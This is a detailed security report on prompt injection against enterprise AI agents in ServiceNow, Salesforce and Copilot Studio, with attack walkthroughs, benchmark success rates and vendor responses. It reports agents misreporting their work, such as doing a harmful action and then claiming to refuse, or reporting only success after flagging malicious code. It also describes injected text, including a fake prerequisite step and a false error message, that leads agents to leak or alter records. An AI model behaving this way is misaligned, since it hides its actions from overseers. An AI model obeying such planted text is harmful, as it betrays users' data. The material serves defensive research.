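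AppOmni doesn't name the agent that assigned the roles. According to its description, the Record Management agent worked only on tickets and similar records, which would not include the table of users' roles. But AppOmni later reported that the same agent could create records in any table. If that is correct, the two agents in the ticket test might have been enough to take over the whole installation.

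ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. AppOmni doesn't report whether the protection missed the planted text or flagged it without blocking it, as Microsoft's safety software did in ShareLeak. The text would have been harder to recognise as hostile than the ticket in AdExchanger's account, because it presented the copying as a step the agent had to complete first instead of telling the agent to ignore its instructions.

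AppOmni's post, like Noma's on ForcedLeak, gives no success rate and doesn't identify the model. It also quotes the planted text only approximately.

ServiceNow also limits how many times in a row an agent can use the same tool, with a default of seven. This might slow down an attacker copying hundreds of tickets, but stealing one ticket takes only one read and one update.

A company that reviews its agents one at a time could easily miss this kind of attack. The categorising agent looks safe on its own because it reads tickets and suggests labels. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agents* describes two other supplied agents as "strictly read-only". That description covers those agents' own tools, but an administrator has to consider the whole team if it includes an agent that can edit records. Willison's lethal trifecta also has to be checked across the team, because one agent can supply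 the untrusted text, another the private data and a third the email tool.

### How far the attack depended on default settings

News reports attributed the attack to default settings. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that attackers could exploit Now Assist's default configurations. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* stated that the attack works only if a customer leaves the platform in its default setup. Costello encouraged this reading by telling reporters that the behaviour followed from "certain default configuration options". ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended.

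ServiceNow's reference page confirms this for agent discovery. It lists a setting that controls discovery in Virtual Agent and leaves it available unless an administrator changes the setting. ServiceNow's *Now Assist in Virtual Agent release notes* add that the chatbot has used AI agents by default since Yokohama Patch 8, and that some agents are enabled from the start.

But AppOmni's post adds that these attacks are "only successful when agent tools are allowed to run fully autonomously". ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* defines two modes, supervised and autonomous, and only a supervised tool needs input from a person while it runs. If the tool that edited ticket 2 had been supervised, the administrator would have had a chance to refuse.

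The supplied agent's editing tool was probably supervised. AppOmni found that the supplied Record Management agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode when it studied BodySnatcher, a separate flaw, in October 2025. The two-ticket attack instead used the tools for reading and updating records, and ServiceNow's documentation doesn't give a mode for either. It would be strange, though, to require approval for creating a record but not for changing one. ServiceNow might have switched the creation tool to supervised mode between Costello's two investigations, but neither report mentions such a change.

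The documentation for the 2026 version of the agent supports the same conclusion. It describes a workflow in which the agent fetches a record, shows it to the user, and makes changes only if the user approves. The approval step may come from the agent's written instructions rather than a setting that the software enforces. If so, planted text could override it.

Tools that customers build also appear to be supervised by default. *AiAgent*, ServiceNow's reference for programmers, lists "copilot" as the default execution mode and "autopilot" as the alternative, which almost certainly mean supervised and autonomous. However, all three tools in the page's sample agent run on autopilot, including one that saves articles to a database. A programmer who adapts the sample will get an agent that changes records without human approval.

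ServiceNow also has an override, which is off by default. AppOmni says that when it is on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. ServiceNow describes the override more narrowly, as a way to run whole workflows without supervision.

| Condition for the two-ticket attack | Does it hold by default? |
|---|---|
| The model supports agent discovery | Yes |
| The agents are on the same team | Yes, once someone deploys them to the same channel |
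| The agents are discoverable | Yes, once someone publishes them |
| The agents have the rights of the person who asks | Yes |
| The tool that edits tickets runs without approval | Probably not |

The default settings let the agents find each other, but Costello probably had to change a setting before they could edit a ticket unattended. AppOmni's post is consistent with this, since it cites "tool setup options" as well as defaults as a cause and describes agents "configured insecurely". TechRadar's claim that the attack requires the default setup is therefore probably wrong, and a company that kept the default settings may have been safer than the headlines implied.

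The default for discovery can still cause harm. A company may choose autonomous mode for a record-editing agent because it trusts the few people who use that agent. Discovery then makes the agent available to other agents on its team, including ones that read text from people the company had no reason to trust. The person who chose autonomous mode may not have known about this. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends supervised mode for sensitive actions, but leaves the decision to whoever creates the tool.

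### BodySnatcher: driving agents with a stolen identity

On 23 October 2025, AppOmni reported to ServiceNow a different kind of flaw, which it named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). An outsider with no ServiceNow account could impersonate an employee by supplying that person's email address, then make an agent act with the employee's rights.

The flaw was in the connection between ServiceNow's chatbot and outside programs such as Slack. Each connection has a secret that works like the outside program's password, and a rule that matches a message's sender to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it used the same secret for every customer. The matching rule accepted an email address alone as proof of identity, so an attacker could bypass the employee's password and second login check.

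AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly minor by itself. An attacker could send the support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator, but would not see the reply. The danger came from an internal routine that started AI agents through the same connection. It could start any active agent the impersonated person was allowed to use, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel.

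Costello used the Record Management agent again, because ServiceNow had supplied it to every customer who installed Now Assist's AI agents. Impersonating an administrator, he told it to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. He then reset the new user's password through the normal "forgot password" page and logged in.

Supervised mode didn't prevent this. The agent paused before each change to ask for confirmation. Costello couldn't see the questions but knew they would come, so he waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. Human approval can stop planted text because someone other than the attacker has to approve the action, but in BodySnatcher the attacker was impersonating that person.

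The model followed instructions from someone whom ServiceNow's software had identified as an administrator, so this was not prompt injection. A model better at ignoring planted text would have done the same, so ServiceNow needed to fix the identity check. GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent's part in the attack better than it describes the failed identity check that made the attack possible.

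In both BodySnatcher and the ticket attack, a powerful agent made a smaller weakness much worse. In BodySnatcher, the agent let an attacker go from sending misleading messages to taking control of a company's ServiceNow installation. AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time, but didn't compare it with others in detail.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report, and emailed its customers the same day. MITRE published the public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), on 12 January. Cloud customers didn't have to do anything, but those who ran ServiceNow on their own servers had to install an update. AppOmni lists the AI agents software as affected from version 5.0.24, but the public record starts at 5.0.26, so a customer running 5.0.24 who checked only the record might have wrongly thought they were safe. The Hacker News (2026)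 reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replaced the shared secrets and removed the Record Management agent from customers' installations. But the documentation from August 2026 includes an agent with the same name that has a tool for creating records. It may be a rebuilt version, since outside AI agents can't use it unless the customer allows them to. ServiceNow lists it as part of a workflow called "Process emails for tasks". Companies that use this workflow have reason to check whose emails it reads, though no one has published an attack on it.

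### Connected Agents in Copilot Studio

Microsoft announced Connected Agents, a similar way for agents to work together, at its Build conference in 2025. If a company has an agent that emails customers, the builder of another agent can connect to it instead of rebuilding the same tool. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* reports that Copilot Studio turned this sharing on for every new agent, so other agents in the same environment (a subdivision of a company's tenant) could use the new agent's tools and data.

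Zenity built a customer support agent that could send email from a company's official address, using its builder's mailbox. An attacker with access to the environment, such as a departing employee, could connect a second agent and use it to send messages in the company's name. Zenity did this successfully in a test.

In the test, the attacker built one agent and deliberately connected it to the other, so the test didn't involve prompt injection. This setup requires permission to build agents in the company's environment. In Costello's attack, the Orchestrator connected the agents during a conversation, and the attacker only needed permission to file a ticket.

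The two systems also differ in whose rights the second agent uses. In Now Assist, that agent has the rights of whoever started the conversation, so the attacker has to wait for someone with enough access. Zenity's support agent always used its builder's mailbox, whoever called it. This made the attack more predictable, but limited it to what the attacker could do with that mailbox.

The misuse was also hard to notice because the support agent's activity log showed nothing when another agent called it. Only the calling agent's log recorded the call, and in this attack the calling agent belonged to the attacker. Zenity adds that builders couldn't see in Copilot Studio which agents had connected to theirs. Zenity sells software that shows these connections, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

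Zenity advises companies to assume that any agent with the feature on is open to anonymous internet users, and eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* repeated the warning. The advice is sensible but exaggerates the exposure, since someone with access to the environment must first connect the agent to a public one. A well-meaning employee could do that without realising the risk. A stranger chatting with the public agent might then be able to send email from the company's official address, even though the support agent's builder never made that agent public.

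## Controlled tests and evidence of real attacks

Noma and AppOmni showed that planted text could make an agent leak data, but neither published a success rate. To judge the risk, a company needs to know how often such attacks work and whether criminals use them. Researchers have measured success rates by running attacks many times, but on agents they set up themselves, not on Agentforce, Now Assist or Copilot Studio. There is much less evidence about criminal use, partly because a successful attack can look like an employee's ordinary work.

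### A shop's catalogue under the attacker's control

In one of the more realistic tests, ServiceNow's research division gave a customer service agent 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging a product or updating an order (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *DoomArena*). The agent looked up products in a catalogue that the attacker controlled. The attacker added text intended to make the agent reveal the customer's personal details, such as name and ZIP code.

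Averaged over three trials, the attack succeeded in 34.8% of tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39.1% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate for the smaller GPT-4o mini was 17.4%, but that model completed just 19.7% of the tasks even without an attack, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions rather than better at resisting them.

Boisvert and colleagues then added a judge, a second copy of GPT-4o that monitored the exchange and stopped the task if it detected an attack. This cut the attack success rate to 8.7% for GPT-4o and 11.3% for Claude. When there was no attack, the judge barely affected Claude's task completion rate, which was 66.1% with the judge and 67.2% without it. During attacks, Claude's completion rate fell from 48.4% to 27.2%, because stopping an attack also stopped the customer's request. Most companies would accept this drop, since a customer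 can ask again or speak to a person.

The other defence was Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, which caught none of the attacks. However, the researchers had set it to detect only one of its 14 categories, code interpreter abuse, which doesn't cover stealing a ZIP code. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well classifiers work in general.

In a separate test, a malicious customer tried to talk an airline's agent into unauthorised compensation or upgrades. This worked in 29.3% of tasks with GPT-4o and 2.7% with Claude. Claude did slightly worse than GPT-4o against the poisoned catalogue, but a company that tested its agent only with hostile chat messages would have considered Claude much safer.

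The catalogue reasonably represents a record that an attacker can write to, because the agent reads it during routine work. The theft was more limited than in ForcedLeak, though, because the agent disclosed details of the customer it was helping and did not have to search a database for other people's.

### Planted instructions in a simulated Salesforce

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, came closer to these products by building working imitations of more than 50 services, including Salesforce, Slack and Gmail, and copying the tools that the real services offer to agents. In each indirect attack, a user gave the agent an ordinary task while an attacker planted instructions in something the agent would read or use. Software then checked the simulated services for actual harm, such as stolen data arriving in the attacker's mailbox.

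In one example, the user asked the agent to check recent emails and deal with any requests. One email was a long compliance newsletter with sensible reminders about passwords and access reviews. Its last item asked for a copy, supposedly as audit evidence, of an access token that someone had posted in a Slack channel. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, found the token and emailed it to the attacker.

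The table shows results for customer database work, which included tasks such as managing leads and handling support cases.

| Software running the agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 3.9% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 40.6% |
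| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 75.2% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 53.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% | 69.9% |

Among the agents that could do the job, attacks succeeded between 3.9% and 69.9% of the time, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal. Resisting attacks did not require a less useful agent, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed about as many ordinary tasks as the others. The software running the model also matters. With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate was 66.4% in one piece of software and 50.9% in another, so knowing which model Agentforce was using would not be enough to determine its rate from this table.

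These rates are also higher than an outsider with a web form could expect, because they include attacks on the agent's tool descriptions and on "skills", the files of reusable instructions that some agents load. An outsider can't normally edit either. When the attacker could plant text only in the content that the agent read, the rate was 39.3% for GPT-5.4 and 57.1% for GPT-5.2.

Chen and colleagues' selection of attacks raised the rates further. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1, and they kept only the attacks that worked. The 57.1% is therefore the share of those attacks that also worked on OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.1.

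The simulated agents acted without human approval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that companies using customer service agents typically require a person to approve high-impact actions, but they expect companies to relax this as automation spreads. Salesforce has made confirmation the default for emails, so an Agentforce agent with default settings would not have sent the token without asking first.

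### Asking a Salesforce agent for confidential data

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Salesforce researchers Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested their own agents, not Agentforce, on a real Salesforce installation. They filled it with data for two fictional companies, with about 29,000 and 55,000 records. The agents could search the records in two of Salesforce's standard ways.

Most of the benchmark measured ordinary office work, but 480 of its 4,280 questions were requests for information the agent should have refused to give, such as another customer's email address or order details, internal sales figures, or unpublished pricing rules. The agents almost never refused. Instructions about confidentiality made them refuse more often, but often worsened their performance on ordinary tasks.

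The questions in this test were open requests with no planted text, so it did not test prompt injection. But if an agent gives out another customer's email address when openly asked, a planted request for it doesn't need to be clever. Tenable's researchers found the same with their AI travel agent, which handed over other customers' bookings when asked.

Another model judged whether each answer clearly refused or showed awareness that the information was confidential, so the result does not measure how often agents leaked information. An agent that tried to answer and failed would have counted as unaware. Such failures were probably common, since leading agents completed only about 58% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks in a single exchange and 35% in longer conversations.

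### False error messages in groups of agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked groups of agents built with the open-source toolkits AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Theirs is the published measurement closest to AppOmni's two-ticket test.

In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file can be read only by running it as a program. One agent reads the message and reports it to the orchestrator, which treats it as another agent's account of a technical problem and tells a different agent to run the program. The program gives the attacker control of the computer. Costello's ticket similarly claimed that the agent could finish its task only after copying another ticket.

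Triedman and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Google, running each combination of model and orchestrator 60 times. When the false error was on a web page, the attack succeeded in 45–64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. Their figures for individual models imply higher averages of 67–77% for AutoGen. Standard "ignore previous instructions" injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

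Stealing data was harder than taking over the computer, probably because it took more steps. With GPT-4o running all the agents in Crew AI, theft succeeded in 37% of runs when the planted text was in a local file and 27% when it was on a web page.

One agent's refusal did not always protect the group. In several runs, the agent that wrote code added a warning that the code was malicious but reported only success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then instructed it to run the code.

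The percentages don't apply to Now Assist. The researchers left out toolkits that need a lot of customisation, which excluded many business products. Their systems included an agent that could run any program, whereas Costello's agents could only read and edit records. The researchers also tested no defences, and the models date from 2024. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism, because the false error worked with several toolkits and most of the models.

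### Why success rates range from 1% to 70%

Success rates were much lower in a public competition. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The rate was 0.5% for the most resistant model and 8.5% for the least resistant. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack met rules on concealment.

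The gap probably exists mainly because the competition counted every failed draft, while Chen and colleagues discarded theirs before measuring. Which figure is more relevant depends on the attacker. Someone who types a first idea into a lead form should expect a rate closer to the competition's. A careful attacker could rent the same platform, build a similar agent and refine the text in private until it works. Their first real attempt would then be more like one of Chen and colleagues' pre-tested attacks.

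Attackers in the competition also had the advantage of seeing the agent's entire conversation, whereas someone who plants a lead sees nothing unless the attack works.

Success also depends on where the text is planted. In *LivePI* (2026), planted emails succeeded in 2–20% of cases, depending on the model. Text in a Gist, a snippet shared through GitHub, failed against four models but succeeded in 20% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

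Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 trials with poisoned industrial documents, of which 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Attempts to falsify the model's output succeeded most often, at rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. Attempts to extract data succeeded in 61–71% of trials.

Two earlier benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, had already measured attack success rates above 60% for leading models, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

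### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

A success rate of 1% per planted record is within the competition's range and sounds reassuring. But an attacker can plant many records. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each attempt, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

| Planted records | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one success |
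|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Web-to-Lead accepts 500 submissions a day by default, so on these assumptions an attacker could be almost certain of success within a day.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because attempts against the same company share a model, filters, settings and employees. All 500 records fail together if nobody at the company asks an agent about leads, or if a filter recognises the wording.

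Suppose, as an extreme case, that one company in a hundred has an agent that always obeys planted text, and the other 99 have agents that never do. The average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks a company at random and sends it 500 records has only a 1% chance of success, because the same agent reads every record. Sending one record to each of 500 randomly chosen companies would bring the chance of at least one success back to about 99%.

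Even those attempts would not be fully independent if all the companies used the same platform, because the companies would share the vendor's filter. Different models also share weaknesses. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time.

For a given average success rate, shared causes of this kind can only reduce the chance of at least one success, so 63% and 99% are upper limits for an attacker who doesn't improve the text along the way. Detection lowers the chance of success further, since 500 strange enquiries in one day are likely to attract attention. An attacker who spread them over several months would be harder to spot.

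### Injections found on the public web

To find indirect injections on public websites, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a large web archive, for known injection phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches, SecurityWeek reported. Many of the results were pranks, attempts to rank higher in search engines, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away from a site. Some were malicious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists attempts to steal API keys and to delete all the files on a user's computer.

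Google's researchers counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. They thought most of the injections they found came from individual website authors who were experimenting or joking, and they saw little use of the advanced methods described in published research. The increase shows growing interest, but it could have started from a very low base.

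Counting prompt injections is hard because text addressed to an AI agent is not necessarily an attack. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, note that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions in web pages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported hidden instructions on live websites. Its article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it, and a simple search for text aimed at AI agents would flag this harmless note.

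These searches are weak evidence about Agentforce, Now Assist or Copilot Studio. Planted leads, tickets and list entries are in companies' private databases, where a search of the public web can't find them. A search for known phrases would also miss planted text like Noma's.

### A real theft of Salesforce data by other means

In August 2025, while ForcedLeak was still unrepaired, criminals stole Salesforce data on a large scale without using prompt injection. They had obtained OAuth credentials, which let one application use another on a customer's behalf. According to Unit 42, citing a notice from the sales software company Salesloft, the criminals used the credentials between 8 and 18 August to copy data from Salesforce customers' systems. The stolen records included accounts, contacts, cases and sales opportunities.

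The theft shows that criminals want the kind of data that researchers took in their demonstrations. It may also help explain why there are no well-documented criminal uses of prompt injection against these platforms. Stolen credentials gave direct access to whole categories of records, whereas ForcedLeak depended on an employee's request and returned little data at a time. If companies protect credentials better, criminals will have more reason to use planted text.

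The criminals apparently searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers sometimes paste these into support cases.

### Why a lack of known attacks proves little

Salesforce reportedly found no exploitation of SalesBleed, but declined to tell The Register, a technology news site, whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. The public record lists no known exploitation of ShareLeak. The lack of known exploitation is less reassuring if attacks could have gone unnoticed.

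The employee using the agent might not notice an attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) defines a "covert" success as one in which the agent obeys the planted text but its final answer shows no trace of this. To stay covert, an attack depends on the agent returning to the user's task afterwards, and an attacker can include an instruction to do so in the planted text. Costello's ticket included one. In the poisoned catalogue test, Claude both leaked the customer's details and completed the customer's request in 18.0% of tasks, nearly half of those in which the attack succeeded.

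An agent's answer can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues often saw agents carry out a harmful action and then refuse the request. In one direct attack, an agent added prohibited text about weapons to a customer's record in the simulated Salesforce, then told the user that it couldn't help. Someone reviewing only the conversation would have counted the attack as blocked.

A security team reviewing database activity would see an employee's account reading records the employee was allowed to read. To recognise an attack, the team would have to connect this activity with the text of the lead and where the answer was sent, information that may be spread over several systems. In ForcedLeak, the request carrying the stolen data went from the employee's browser to Noma's server without passing through Salesforce's servers. Browsers can report requests that a Content Security Policy blocks, but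 this one went to a permitted domain, so it did not trigger a report.

Salesforce could therefore have searched leads and agents' answers for signs of ForcedLeak, if it had stored them, but it could not have seen the theft itself. A customer might have found the request in its own network logs if it had known the attacker's domain, which it would have had little reason to suspect before Noma published its findings.

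Attackers can also remove evidence. Unit 42 observed that the criminals who used stolen credentials in August 2025 deleted their queries to hide their activity. An attacker who only plants text has less control over a company's records, but the attack in the two-ticket test erased its own instructions by overwriting the ticket that contained them.

People whose data has been leaked can do little to help trace the leak. A sales prospect who starts getting phishing emails, for example, can't tell which of the many companies holding her address leaked it.

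### Counting exposed agents

A count of exposed agents would help companies judge the risk even without any known attacks, but outsiders can't easily make one. They can find chat agents on public websites and can recognize Web-to-Lead forms by the Salesforce address in their HTML, but they can't see whether an agent reads the form submissions, what else it can look up, or whether it needs approval to send an email. Counting the forms would greatly overstate the number of companies at risk, and counting public chat agents would miss the internal ones that Noma and Capsule attacked.

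Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft are better placed because they store the relevant settings on their systems. Salesforce, for example, could count the tenants that have both a public lead form and an agent with access to leads, and publish the total without naming customers.

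## Product defect or customer configuration: how the vendors responded

Vendors usually decide whether a reported attack counts as a flaw in the product, and they also hold the data that would show who is exposed. Two attacks that Capsule published on the same day show how much these decisions can differ. ShareLeak and PipeLeak both began with text typed into a form and ended with an agent emailing customer records to an outsider. Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number. Salesforce called the way PipeLeak sent data out "configuration-specific", CSO Online reported, and pointed to optional settings for human approval.

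Whether a flaw is called a product defect or a configuration issue determines who has to fix it. A vendor can fix a defect in a cloud product for every customer at once, but each customer has to find and correct its own configuration. VentureBeat warned in *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* that if vendors call these attacks configuration issues, companies' security chiefs "carry the risk alone".

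### How the vendors classified each finding

| Finding | Default or design involved | Who could change it | Vendor's classification | Changed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's emailed injection, Copilot Studio | Screening of text that reaches the agent | Microsoft, though the customer chose whose emails could start the agent | Critical information disclosure | Yes, apparently with a filter |
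| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | A lapsed domain on Salesforce's own list, and no check on web addresses in answers | Salesforce | Vulnerability, no CVE reported | Yes |
| Two-ticket attack, Now Assist | Agent discovery switched on and agents grouped automatically | The customer's administrators, or ServiceNow for new defaults | Intended behaviour | Not by February 2026 |
| BodySnatcher, ServiceNow | One secret shared by all customers | ServiceNow | Vulnerability with a CVE | Yes |
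| Tenable's travel agent, Copilot Studio | Tools that work on whole entries | The agent's builder | None reported | No change reported |
| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | Form text joined to the agent's instructions | Microsoft | Vulnerability with a CVE | Yes, by an undisclosed method |
| PipeLeak, Agentforce | Emails sent without approval | The customer, or Salesforce for new defaults | "Configuration-specific", no CVE | Yes, reportedly |
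| SalesBleed, Agentforce | A faulty address filter, and Slack posts without approval | Salesforce | Repaired, no CVE | Yes |

The vendors made a change in six of the eight cases, including one in which the customer's choices mattered a good deal. Zenity's emailed injection worked on a test agent that Zenity had built itself and that any incoming email could start. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* warns builders against letting any email start an agent. According to its account for the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity still reported the problem to Microsoft because the agent ran on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft rated the finding critical and did not reject it as the builder's mistake.

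Tenable's travel agent was different because restricting the "update item" tool could have broken customers' agents, whereas Microsoft could filter hostile emails without that risk.

### ServiceNow's "as designed" reply

Costello demonstrated the two-ticket attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his post. They told him the system was operating "as designed", according to AdExchanger, and Costello summed up the reply as "a feature and not a bug". ServiceNow then revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of letting agents communicate, crediting Costello and AppOmni.

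The vendor's reply is more defensible than it sounds. Agent discovery is meant to let one agent hand work to another, and the administrator's account had permission for every step in the attack. Costello's own post for AppOmni describes the attack as "entirely enabled by controllable configurations". The customer could have separated the agents or required approval before one of them edited a ticket.

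But the fact that the software worked "as designed" doesn't settle whether that design should be the default. ServiceNow evidently thought the risk serious enough to warn its customers by email, but a warning is a weak substitute for a safer default. Publishing an agent makes it discoverable, and the person who publishes a new one six months later may not have read the email.

In the latest dated account, from February 2026, AdExchanger reported that discovery was still on by default. Upgrades can change defaults, so a customer needs to check the setting in its own tenant.

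ServiceNow responded very differently to the same researcher's report of BodySnatcher, which it repaired within a week. AdExchanger presents this as a stark contrast between an obvious bug and a subtler risk that ServiceNow left to customers. The flaws themselves explain part of the difference. No company intends its software to accept an email address as proof of identity, so repairing BodySnatcher involved no tradeoff, whereas turning discovery off would have removed a feature that some customers wanted.

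### Salesforce's changing position on approval

Salesforce introduced its confirmation requirements in August 2025, before either ForcedLeak or PipeLeak became public. In its 25 August notice in *Security Advisories*, Salesforce described the change as applying to all of Agentforce's standard actions but listed only eight, so customers could not tell from the notice whether unlisted actions were covered. For customer-built actions, Salesforce recommended confirmation but did not require it.

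Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that Salesforce later made confirmation the default for emails. In a copy of VentureBeat's article from the day it was published, Salesforce only recommends human approval, so the company probably made or announced the change later. Claw Times got the history of the ShareLeak patch wrong, so its account of the new default warrants some caution.

The new default also does not cover actions that customers build. According to Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, these can still send email without confirmation unless someone turns confirmation on for each action. A company that replaced the standard email action with its own version, and left confirmation off, would itself reintroduce PipeLeak's exposure.

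If Salesforce did change the default, the change is weak evidence that it considered the old one at fault. A vendor may act because it is best placed to, whoever caused the problem. When criminals used Salesloft's credentials to steal customer data in August 2025, Salesforce announced that the incident "did not stem from a vulnerability within the core Salesforce platform", but still disconnected every Salesloft product the next day. If customers and journalists treated every safer default as an admission of fault, vendors would have a reason to introduce fewer of them.

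Still, the change weakens the description "configuration-specific", because customers who had never opened the approval settings were exposed before it.

### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE number

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE numbers. Many software companies are authorities for their own products, so a vendor often decides whether a flaw in its own product enters the public list. MITRE's record for ShareLeak lists Microsoft as the assigner. Microsoft reserved the number on 30 December 2025, 25 days after it confirmed the flaw.

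Flaws in cloud-hosted products can receive CVE numbers even when customers can't patch them. The ShareLeak record, for example, has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", a label for products that run only on the vendor's servers. ServiceNow had a practical reason to publish a CVE record for BodySnatcher, because some customers had to install the update themselves.

VentureBeat reported that Capsule called Microsoft's decision to issue a CVE "highly unusual" for prompt injection in a platform for building agents. Microsoft had issued a CVE for EchoLeak in 2025, but that attack targeted a ready-made assistant, where the vendor chooses the tools and data sources and can hardly blame the customer's design. Copilot Studio leaves those choices to the customer, but Microsoft still accepted responsibility for how its software handled form entries.

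Salesforce's advisories suggest a different practice. They list 13 CVE numbers from summer 2025 for Tableau Server, a data analysis product that customers install themselves. They also list five for Omnistudio, which Salesforce files under its main cloud platform, so the company does not limit CVE numbers to software that customers install. The changes to Agentforce appear under the heading "Security Advisory" instead of "Vulnerability", with no CVE numbers. A copy of the list that runs to 2 October 2025, a week after Noma published, has no entry for ForcedLeak. Salesforce announced the restriction on web addresses in a separate alert.

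VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor a public advisory for PipeLeak, one of the later attacks on Agentforce. CSO Online wrote that PipeLeak had reportedly missed "the bar for categorization", but did not say who set that bar or what it was. 三村 also found no CVE for SalesBleed, another of the later attacks.

Salesforce may not regard prompt injection as the kind of flaw that should get a CVE number, but its public language is ambiguous. In its statement to Hackread, it called ForcedLeak a "vulnerability", then described defences against prompt injection as "a complex and evolving area".

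A missing CVE number causes practical problems even when customers have nothing to install, because security teams use software that tracks these numbers and flags the ones affecting their products. After ForcedLeak, customers needed to search old leads for planted instructions, and after PipeLeak they had reason to check what their agents had emailed. VentureBeat advises security chiefs to press Salesforce for a CVE number.

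A CVE number alone would not have helped administrators much. The ShareLeak record has one, but Microsoft's one-sentence description is uninformative. Salesforce's August 2025 advisories had no CVE numbers but were more useful, because Salesforce identified the danger as prompt injection and named the affected actions.

### Who set the severity scores

Noma, the security firm that discovered ForcedLeak, gave it a score of 9.4, according to Dataconomy. Hackread reports that the score was initially 9.1. Microsoft gave ShareLeak, which affected its own product, a 7.5. Each company had an interest in the result, so the two scores are poor evidence that ForcedLeak was the more dangerous attack.

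A CVSS base score comes from a formula, so someone who publishes the underlying ratings lets others check it. Microsoft's record includes them. For an easy internet attack that needs no account and seriously harms confidentiality, version 3.1 of the formula, which Microsoft used, produces quite different scores when one or two other ratings change:

| Other ratings for such an attack | Score |
|---|---|
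| The victim has to do something, and no other harm follows | 6.5 |
| The victim does nothing, and no other harm follows (Microsoft's ratings for ShareLeak) | 7.5 |
| As for ShareLeak, but the damage reaches beyond the flawed component | 8.6 |
| The damage reaches beyond the component, and the attacker can also alter some data | 9.3 |

Scorers can reasonably disagree about these ratings for an AI agent. When an employee asks a routine work question about a lead, one scorer might count that as an action by the victim and another might not. It is also unclear where the "component" ends when an agent reads records in one product and emails them through another. This uncertainty could explain why EchoLeak received both a 9.3 and a 7.5.

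Noma's test showed only a loss of confidentiality, which scores at most 8.6 under CVSS 3.1. A 9.4 under that version must include harm that Noma warned about but did not demonstrate, such as altered records. Rating the losses of confidentiality and integrity as serious would give 9.1, and adding a minor disruption of the service would give 9.4. Noma may have arrived at its figures differently, or used the newer version 4.0, which calculates scores differently. The Hacker News, Dataconomy and Hackread all reported a score without the ratings behind it.

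Microsoft labelled ShareLeak "critical" on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score in the "high" band. CISA, which adds its own assessment to the public record, judged the flaw more harshly than Microsoft's score did, rating its technical impact "total". In CISA's scheme, "total" can mean either full control of the software or disclosure of everything on it, so the rating doesn't contradict Microsoft's claim that attackers could not alter data. CISA also considered the attack automatable, which fits an agent that starts whenever someone submits a form.

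The record also lists working attack code as "unproven", which slightly lowers the score when current conditions are factored in. Microsoft last updated the record on 1 April 2026, two weeks before Capsule publicly described its working attack.

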